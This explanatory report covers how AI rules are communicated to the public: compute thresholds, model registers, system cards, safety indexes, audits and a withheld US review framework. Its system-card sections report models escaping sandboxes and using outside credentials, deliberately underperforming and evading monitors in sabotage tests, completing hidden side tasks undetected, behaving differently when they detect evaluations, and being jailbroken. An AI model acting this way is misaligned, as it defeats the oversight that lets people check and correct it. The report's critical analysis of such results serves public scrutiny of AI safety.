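The EU's backup also makes its rule harder to state, so "more than 10^25" is a useful but incomplete summary. A developer above the line can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the line. After a designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but it must wait at least six months.

A rule can have exceptions without confusing people. Drivers understand that ambulances may break the speed limit, because they can see the ambulance and guess the reason. An AI exemption would be about as easy to understand if the Commission named the model and explained the exemption in a sentence or two. Otherwise, outsiders could not tell a sensible exemption from a favour to a company.

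California's revenue condition is easy to understand, but it can have odd results. The last two models in the table could be the same model a year apart. Its developer would take on the full duties because sales had grown, though the model might be no more dangerous than before. The legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier explains the exemption better than any theory about which models are risky.

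Changes to the threshold are harder to explain, because there can be good reasons both to raise it and to lower it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, while a regulator with too few staff may want to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 so that officials could focus on a manageable number of truly frontier models. They thought thresholds worked best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

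In their study, they also ask what the EU is trying to achieve with its computing threshold. If it wants early warning of new capabilities, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. If it wants to cover every model above a certain level of capability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. Until officials say which they want, the public cannot tell whether a higher threshold means better targeting or weaker protection.

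California considered letting its attorney general adjust the bill's definitions. Legislators removed that power when they narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. These concessions alone do not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Removing the attorney general's power may even help the public follow the rule, since changing the threshold now takes a new law, which legislators have to debate and vote on in public.

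The California Department of Technology will advise the legislature every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until June 2026 and lists what the department must consider, including whether the test could be simpler and whether people outside the company could verify the result. The list does not include whether the public could understand the test.

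### What citizens can find out

No survey of whether people understand compute thresholds has come to light. It is still possible to compare what governments publish with what a citizen would need to know:

| Question | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| What does the rule count? | Operations used in training | Operations used in training and later modifications |
| What does the number stand for? | "High-impact capabilities" | Models at the frontier, which might contribute to a catastrophe |
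| Who checks? | The Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general enforces the law |
| Which models does it cover? | The Commission must publish a list but does not appear to have done so | The state is not required to publish a list |
| What happens next? | Tests, possible restrictions and fines | Reports by the developer, with fines for violations |

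Both governments answer the first question, though in language meant for engineers and lawyers. Both still do better than the US federal government, which has not published the threshold for its own testing framework. The Commission's website summarizes Article 51, but the summary repeats "high impact capabilities" and "floating point operations" without explaining either. McMahon and Naylor's experiment suggests that shorter sentences would not help much if the ideas stayed this hard.

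The European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains in plainer language that the rules for the most advanced models address dangers such as chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. But it does not mention the compute threshold, so readers have to work out for themselves how the threshold relates to these dangers.

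California's law describes the danger in terms that are easy to picture. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also replaced the figure of 10^26 operations with a plainer description, saying the main targets are developers with an "extraordinarily high amount of compute power" and over $500 million in revenue. However, few citizens read committee analyses, and neither text explains why 10^26 operations should indicate danger.

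The third question has a formal answer in both places, but it is less clear whether anyone can check the developers' figures. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. Officials could compare the formula's estimate with the hardware-based one, or investigate a model that performed suspiciously well for its reported compute. Undeclared training runs would be harder to find. Records from cloud companies could help, but Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators the authority to demand them.

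Outsiders are even less able to estimate training compute with C = 6ND, because most leading developers keep N and D secret. When Erben and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek was the only major developer of reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods and how it divided its compute. California requires developers to publish a report on each frontier model, with details such as its release date and languages, but the report does not have to include training compute. A journalist therefore cannot use these reports to check whether a company has correctly decided which of its models the law covers.

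Citizens who suspect a problem can report it. The EU has an online complaint tool for AI systems supervised by the AI Office, and separate channels for company insiders and for businesses that build on other companies' models. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may ignore the public's. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, but it will contain only anonymized, combined information, so readers may not learn which products were involved in the incidents.

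### Registers of models

The biggest gap is that people cannot look up which models the rules cover, and a public register would fill it. The European Commission's *Article 52* already requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. Secrecy should rarely justify leaving a released model off the list, because the entry would only need to show that the model exceeded the computing threshold, not by how much.

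New York will take a more limited approach. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the state will start publishing a list in 2027 of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will show which companies admit that the law applies to them. But because a company may offer many models, chatbot users won't be able to tell from the list whether the law covers the model they are using.

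Canada's experience shows that a register can be long and still tell people little. In November 2025 its federal government published a register of the AI systems its departments use. Listing the models that private companies build is a different task, but deciding what to put in each entry is a similar problem. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations, for the information each entry gave about the data, the officials who used the system and the uncertainty in its results.

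About a quarter of the entries did not describe the system's data practices. Others referred only to "internal documents" or data from SharePoint, a file-sharing program. Few explained how staff learned to interpret a system's output or recognise its mistakes. Many described error-prone tasks, such as sorting or summarising documents, without mentioning that the system could be wrong. One entry described a system that automatically verifies identity documents when "certain criteria are met", but did not explain the criteria, which people would want to know if their application went wrong.

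The register was of some use to researchers, who could work out from it that Microsoft had supplied 46 of the systems and that one border-security tool drew on 28 separate banks of personal information. Intermediaries can make good use of a complete, searchable list, as Ho did with San Diego's restaurant inspections. But Das and colleagues concluded that the register made AI systems visible without making it easy to challenge them. They studied only the entries, not how the systems performed. Their coding involved judgement, and they did not measure how consistently different coders would have classified the same text. It is easier to confirm that information is missing from the register than to confirm their broader claim that it presents AI as a reliable tool rather than a way of making decisions that people might contest.

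*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that disclosure is meaningful when it connects to people's lives and gives them some way to act. For a register of AI models, this would mean listing the products that run on each model, since few users of an app know which model it uses. Each entry could also explain why the rules cover the model, which body is responsible, what that body has done so far and how to complain. If a model leaves the register, its entry should stay visible, with the date and reason for its removal.

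### Explaining the line, or replacing it

A register would work better if it stated plainly what the threshold is for. The Commission could write: "Training the most powerful AI models takes a huge amount of computing. We use the amount of computing that went into a model to decide whether it needs extra safety checks. You cannot tell from this list whether a model is safe or dangerous."

The last sentence matters because people can read too much into an official label, as many did with FDA approval. Some might take "systemic risk" as a finding that a model is dangerous, while others might assume that a listed model had passed a government test. The Commission could test its wording on readers, as the Bank of England did, and ask them what they think it means for a model to be on the list.

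Each change to the threshold should also come with a date and a reason. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, many people would hear only that it had relaxed its rules for AI. An honest notice would state how many models would lose the extra duties, why officials thought those models no longer needed them, and what would happen if the officials were wrong. Erben and colleagues suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year. This would keep it current, but few people would remember the number if it changed at every review. The rule would be easier to follow if regular reviews usually left the threshold unchanged.

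They also suggested a threshold that moves automatically, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. "Anything at least a tenth as big as the biggest" is easier to understand than 10^25 and needs no updating. But companies rarely publish the size of their largest runs, so even people who understood the rule would not know where the threshold was. A company could also raise the threshold by training a bigger model, and the rules would then no longer cover competitors' older models that fell below it.

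Lawmakers could set the threshold in dollars instead. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that New York's original bill covered models that had used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. Most people have a better sense of $100 million than of 10^26. But the cost of the same training run depends on what a company pays for chips, electricity or cloud services, and it falls as hardware improves. Outsiders would find cost no easier to check than computing power, and companies would have some freedom in how they calculated it. The final law dropped the cost test and adopted California's revenue condition, which is easier to verify for companies that publish audited accounts but measures the developer instead of the model.

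A trigger based on capability would mean the most to the public. People can understand why a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon needs extra checks. The EU's law already allows classification by capability, but regulators need reliable tests for it. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now. It points out that models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests and that developers have no standard way of running these tests, but it still calls for a capability-based alternative to the compute threshold.

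Capability tests also require a trained model, so a developer might not learn that it needed stronger security until after it had trained a model that thieves would want to steal. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Regulators could use compute to decide which models to test, and the results to decide which duties apply. The public explanation could then focus on capabilities and leave the number of operations to the technical explanation.

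## Published safety reports on AI models

Compute thresholds determine which models need extra checks, but the public learns the results mainly from reports that the developers write themselves. Many of the checks are evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A capability evaluation might test whether a model can help design a virus, while a behaviour evaluation might test whether it stays within the limits a user has set. Developers also test their safeguards, often by asking people to try to get past them.

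Answering one safety question usually takes several tests. For example, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where the company treated anything above 0.80 as notable. On virology questions that included images, the model scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. But in a test of DNA design, it met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that this test predicts success in a real laboratory. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median usefulness rating of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time.

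Anthropic concluded that the model might have crossed the company's threshold for this danger, and applied safeguards as if it had. People at the company made this judgement by weighing conflicting results, none of which was decisive on its own. A public summary that gave only the scores would therefore leave out the most important step.

### How the results reach the public

The main document is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover all its models at a given date. Each system card explains how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report, so readers need both documents to follow the company's full reasoning.

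Developers also publish safety frameworks, such as Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which set out in advance the capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. The company's *Frontier safety* web page lists four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026, so a reader comparing two reports a year apart has to check whether the rules changed in between. Google DeepMind puts its full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in shorter model cards.

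California's SB 53 made some of this compulsory in January 2026. The largest developers must publish their frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact passages to protect security or trade secrets, but should describe what they removed and why. They also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the public does not see these summaries. New York will require similar publications from 2027. Neither law requires a version that an ordinary reader could follow.

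The EU's AI regulator receives much more information about models than the public does. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their full framework and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They agree to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. This protects sensitive details but leaves journalists and researchers less to check the summaries against.

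### Finding the conclusion in a system card

Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each published a long system card in the first days of September 2026:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1 September | 3 September |
| Length | More than 200 pages, or about 390,000 characters | About 250,000 characters, including appendices added later that month |
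| Main risk conclusion | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low rather than very low" | The model has reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability |
| Where it appears | Page 2, late in a long paragraph | The first paragraph |
| US school grade needed to read the passage | About 17 | About 18 |

Both companies put the conclusion near the front, so a lay reader who opened either document could find it within a few minutes. Understanding it is harder. The grades in the table come from the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

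grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Anthropic's paragraph has 195 words in seven sentences and about 364 syllables, which puts it at roughly a grade 17 reading level, a year beyond a four-year university degree. The OpenAI figure is for the first numbered point in its summary, which explains the "Critical" rating. The Bank of England's technical summary, which most readers struggled with, was lower, at grade 15.

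However, the formula is a poor guide to single sentences. In its key sentence, Anthropic rates the chance of catastrophe from "alignment risks" as "low rather than very low". That sentence scores about grade 8 because most of its words are short. But to understand it, a reader has to know that "alignment" concerns whether a model acts as its developers intend, and that the danger is that a model does great harm on its own initiative. In its key sentence, OpenAI explains that Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That sentence has 34 words and scores about grade 18, yet it gives a much clearer idea of what could go wrong. McMahon and Naylor's distinction between hard wording and hard ideas applies here too.

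A reader could also miss that Anthropic's assessment had worsened. The phrase "low rather than very low" reflects an increase in risk, which the company attributed to greater uncertainty after recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later it published another *System Card* (2026), for Claude Opus 5.5. The conclusion is again on page 2, but Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains" low. Someone who started with the later card would learn the current level but not that it had recently risen.

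OpenAI's summary has a different weakness, because it puts one of the document's most worrying findings fifth, under a heading that few people outside the field would recognise as a warning. The summary also appears on its own web page as *Safety overview* (2026), a list of seven points that would take about five minutes to read. The first point explains the cyber danger, and the next three cover better resistance to misuse, better alignment and wider monitoring. The fifth, headed "GPT‑6 Astra's monitorability has decreased", discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

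### One finding in three layers

Layered communication, which the Bank of England used for its interest rate decisions, could make such findings easier to follow. A result from November 2026 shows what information each layer would have to keep. Anthropic had just released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

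One test placed models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that is supposed to limit what a model can reach. The testers had deliberately weakened it. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Three layers might present the result like this:

| Layer | Possible content |
|---|---|
| One line | "In a test with deliberately weak security, the new Claude model broke its limits in about 3 of 100 scenarios, down from 39, but it may have recognised the test." |
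| Short summary | "Testers put the model in a closed computing environment with gaps in its security. In about 3 of 100 scenarios it used passwords or files from outside. An older model, Mythos 5, did so in 39 of 100, and another recent model, Opus 5.5, in about 3. The test does not show how often this happens in everyday use. The model often suspects that it is in a test and may behave better when it does." |
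| Full report | The number of scenarios and the margin of error; how testers weakened the sandbox; what counted as a violation; which version of the model they used; how often it suspected a test, and whether it behaved differently when it did |

Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, used outside credentials or files in 3.3% of scenarios. The new model looks far better behaved than Mythos 5 but about the same as Opus 5.5, so the short summary should include both comparisons.

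People often see only the headline of a news story. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) put the result in the headline and added in the description underneath that it came from controlled testing. The headline was accurate, but a reader who saw nothing else might have thought that models were regularly escaping from Anthropic's computers. A company that wants headlines to include its caveat has to write one short enough to fit.

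### When a model recognises the test

The hardest caveat to explain is that a model may notice it is being tested and change its behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic's own figure was different, at 43%, because it counted how often the possibility of a test seemed to affect what the model did, while the institute counted how often the model considered that possibility. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs of test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the awareness seemed to have shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts,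 compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A newspaper that printed either the institute's figure or Anthropic's without its definition would mislead people.

Neither figure measures whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card and also calls its wording on the 43% confusing. The post attracted little attention, but some arithmetic shows that the objection is a good one.

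Suppose that testers ran 1,000 sandbox scenarios and the model suspected a test in 960 of them, the same share as in the UK institute's tests. A 3.1% violation rate would mean it broke its limits 31 times. Its violation rate in the 40 scenarios where it suspected nothing could then be anywhere from zero, if all 31 violations happened when it suspected a test, to 78%, if all 31 happened when it didn't. The real figure is probably far from either extreme, and the model may have suspected the sandbox test more or less often than the institute's tests. But the overall rate is compatible with both extremes, so it is weak evidence by itself of how the model behaves when it thinks its actions are real.

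The same doubt applies to the improvement since Mythos 5. The newer model may be better at respecting limits, or better at recognising when it is being tested on them. To tell which, Anthropic would have to report results separately for cases where the model showed signs of suspecting a test and cases where it didn't, or make the model less likely to suspect a test and run the test again.

Companies do publish the caveat, but often far from the conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August summarises its findings from page 9 and discusses on page 68 the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the same seven points as the web page, but its point on alignment adds a sentence mentioning "the limitations introduced by evaluation awareness" and directing readers to a later section. More people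 are likely to read the shorter web page, which lacks that sentence.

Monitoring real use provides a partial check on a model's behaviour. Anthropic monitors how its own staff use its models, and it found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. That could still mean almost 100 cases in every million. The figure also includes only the cases that monitoring detected, and Anthropic reported in the same system card that the model was among its most capable at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

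### What research on readers has found

Researchers do not seem to have tested what ordinary people understand after reading a frontier model's system card. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of AI documents, and much of it measures opinions rather than understanding. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) asked AI practitioners to compare ordinary model cards with a reorganised version. Of 62 responses, 58 favoured the new version for understanding a task quickly. But the study did not test whether practitioners understood the new version better, and they already know the vocabulary, unlike most ordinary readers.

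Fewer studies involve non-experts. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) cites a study by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts rated longer AI model cards as less understandable than short ones. It also reports its own experiment with 235 people, including members of the American public. Participants read either a short card or a full report on a proposed use of AI, then wrote an email supporting or opposing it. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Like the Bank of England's grocery question, this experiment tested what people could do with the information. However, a proposed use of AI is easier to picture than the risk that a model will evade its monitors.

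*Evaluation Cards* (2026) applies the layered approach to test results. Its default summary is for regulators and non-technical readers, and researchers can switch to a detailed view of the same records. Where a developer has not documented its method, the summary reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Most company summaries don't point out such gaps. People who tried the cards said in interviews that they liked them and thought they saved time, but the researchers did not test whether people understood them. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal, recommends testing such reports on their intended readers. A company could test its own summary at little cost by asking a few hundred people what the main danger is, whether it has grown, and what the tests could not establish.

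### Risk levels, grades and indexes

Most people will see AI safety results as a single word, letter or number. The companies' own risk levels cannot be compared with each other. Anthropic's "low" is its estimate of the risk of catastrophe that remains with its safeguards in place. OpenAI's "Critical" describes what a model could do in cyberattacks before safeguards are applied. A newspaper that put the two words side by side would make OpenAI's model look far more dangerous than Anthropic's.

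Companies also decide for themselves when a model reaches the next level. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, part of a long-running series on system cards, Mowshowitz (2026) calls these assessments "ultimately ... a function of vibes", because the scores go up and the company then judges whether they have gone up enough. Mowshowitz thinks most of the decisions are good and tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low, but disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. That threshold depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. Days before the model's release, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic had also revised the threshold in its August risk report, so outsiders need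 to find out which version applied before they can understand the decision.

The AI Safety Index gives letter grades to whole companies. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. A panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D-. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

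A single letter grade is easy to remember, but it combines scores that readers might want to see separately. If the six areas counted equally, a company with one A, one B, three Cs and a D would average 2.3 on the usual four-point scale, about a C+. A company with a C+ in every area would get the same grade, though the first company might be careless about the danger a reader cares about most. The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company may score badly. Outside experts do the grading, but the institute chose the areas, and its own position on how dangerous AI is shaped that choice. The grades could also drift upwards, as restaurant grades did.

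Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, from training data to risks. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, an image generator, each scored 14. The researchers had made the questions more demanding, which may explain part of the fall. The index measures only what companies release, so IBM's score does not mean that its models are the safest or that the public understands what it publishes. When the first edition appeared in 2023, EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, objected that many of the questions did not measure transparency.

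The UK's AI Security Institute reports on trends and does not grade companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems and lists the public among its audiences. The government published the report with a press release and the *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, which promises "accessible, data-driven insights".

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement.

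Most people can understand hours and minutes, so time is a better public measure than a score out of one. But "40-fold" makes the safeguards sound stronger than they were, since a skilled team could still defeat them within hours. The release discloses that every system tested remained vulnerable, but the same sentence ends with "huge strides are being made". It also says that protection varies between companies but does not rank them, which is little help to someone choosing a chatbot. The United States has halted its government test reports, so the public has fewer official results to compare with the companies' accounts.

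### Who vouches for the results

Even a clear report is of limited use if nobody independent has checked it. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself and chose outside organisations to do others. These organisations can find things that the company might miss. One saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic reported the incident, but it also rated the severity as low and wrote the account that the public reads. Busuioc and colleagues would call such an account communication rather than disclosure.

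The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rely "entirely" on companies' own tests or on testers they select. That is slightly overstated, because the UK institute is a government body and has published findings that are awkward for developers. But the concern about incentives is sound, because a private tester that depends on a few large companies for work has reason not to upset them, even if no one asks it to soften a report.

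The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse between developers and auditors. It would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, with direct government oversight, and assign them to audits so that companies could not choose their own auditors. Fees from companies that opted in would fund the system and help new auditing firms enter the market. The federation prefers this to testing by an independent agency partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened such agencies' independence.

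Neutral assignment deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, and most people could easily understand why a company should not choose its own examiner. But joining would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result might stay out. If the clearinghouse relied on fees from a handful of companies, it would also have a reason to keep them happy. Public reports on each audit would make undue leniency easier to spot, but only if they included enough detail for other experts to question the findings.

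California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 in 2025. Another bill that year, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers who volunteered. Its original version offered certified companies some protection in lawsuits, which would encourage them to take part but also to look for the most lenient certifier. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted compulsory audits and that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. Six large companies have also agreed to hire outside auditors under a White House accord.

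Auditors could check whether a company's summary matches its evidence, but the public would still need to see some of the results. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026), who helped set up the US government's testing unit and now runs an AI company, wants the unit to publish some of its evaluations while keeping others classified. The published results would show what each system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. Company summaries cover this last point least well, and a good account of it would include the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested.

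Taylor considers the objection that published tests would show attackers what to evade. He replies that the government publishes the algorithms that protect its own systems, and that people trust these algorithms because experts can examine them openly. The comparison only partly works. A good encryption algorithm stays secure when everyone knows how it works, as long as the keys are secret, but an AI evaluation can lose its value once its questions are public, because developers may train on them and models may recognise them. A testing body could publish its methods, its results and some retired questions, and keep the current ones secret. Accredited auditors could then inspect the secret questions and report whether the published description of them was fair.

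## The unpublished US framework for testing AI models

Until June 2026 the US government published some of its own test results for AI models. A small Commerce Department unit ran the tests. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump. In September 2025 CAISI reported that the most secure model it tested from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Most people could follow that comparison, although a government that promotes American AI had an obvious interest in making it.

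The administration has since stopped these reports. It has also written new rules for reviewing the most powerful models before release but has declined to publish them. Journalists and researchers therefore cannot read the rules and explain them to the public, as they can with system cards, which are hard for ordinary people to understand.

### From an executive order to a private briefing

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. According to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, three agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), had 60 days to build a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, of models' cyber capabilities and use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a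 voluntary framework for reviewing such models.

The framework would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a model before its release, and let selected "trusted partners" use the model early. These details come from *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit to get the framework published. Trump's AI safety order classified the benchmark but not the framework. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out reading this part of the order as a mandatory licensing scheme.

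The following week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. The instruction came amid worries that criminals or terrorists could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

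On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within 90 minutes. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used this power to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but companies deciding whether to join a voluntary framework now knew that the government could also act without their consent.

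On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. According to The Next Web, the official said it was not classified, but that this did not mean the government was "going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day officials briefed a group of companies. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that the officials also planned a public event to promote the framework, though the public would still be unable to read it. CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

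### What has leaked out

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the August briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

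The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and modify them. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding them later. The exemption is surprising because the models that worry Washington most include open-weight ones from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A practical reason for the exemption is that nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, but that would also be a reason to test such models before release.

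Companies were encouraged to submit models that were nearly ready to launch. This makes the tests more realistic, because the government examines something close to what customers will use. But a developer may already have used the model internally for months by then, and the review would come too late to catch harm from that use.

An ordinary person cannot find out whether the government has checked a particular chatbot. The administration has not published the threshold, the names of the companies that agreed to take part, or a list of models it has reviewed. Nor has it said whether a developer whose model does badly must delay the release or strengthen the safeguards, or can ignore the result. The EU's compute threshold is hard to understand, but people can look it up and see what duties follow from it.

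### A lawsuit and a lot of grey boxes

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency does not release them. Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework and related records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration has used regulatory power to play companies off against one another, and so should not expect the public to trust it blindly.

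Other groups besides Protect Democracy wanted the framework published. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had written to the White House to ask for its publication.

The government released the first records quickly. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported on 15 September that they ran to 132 pages, with nearly everything redacted. They revealed little beyond the participation of two senior technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, in the discussions.

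Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the administration had declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the refusal letter, dated 30 October, and the government's index of what it withheld:

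| Records | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of internal advice |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | The privacy of internal and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and commercial confidentiality |

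The index lists the framework as seven pages long, which is short enough for a journalist to explain. It also lists messages about trusted partners dated from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was clearing organisations for early access more than a month before it finished the framework.

Two of the government's reasons for withholding the framework look doubtful. The national security exemption covers only classified information, but in August an official described the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it since, or may consider parts of it classified, but it withheld all seven pages. The exemption for internal advice mainly protects discussion before a decision, and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Mitchell that final decisions like this are "textbook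 public records". Defenders of the secrecy replied that the document is still evolving. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these arguments by 6 November.

### Who the government's testers answer to

CAISI changed its name in the autumn to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), explains that an executive order of 29 September told agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI, without changing the legal definition. Most researchers use the term for AI far more capable than people. A citizen who saw the new name could easily think the unit had nothing to do with ordinary chatbots.

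The unit has also moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information on 12 October, described a plan for three of the unit's senior officials to report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cited two former officials who said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

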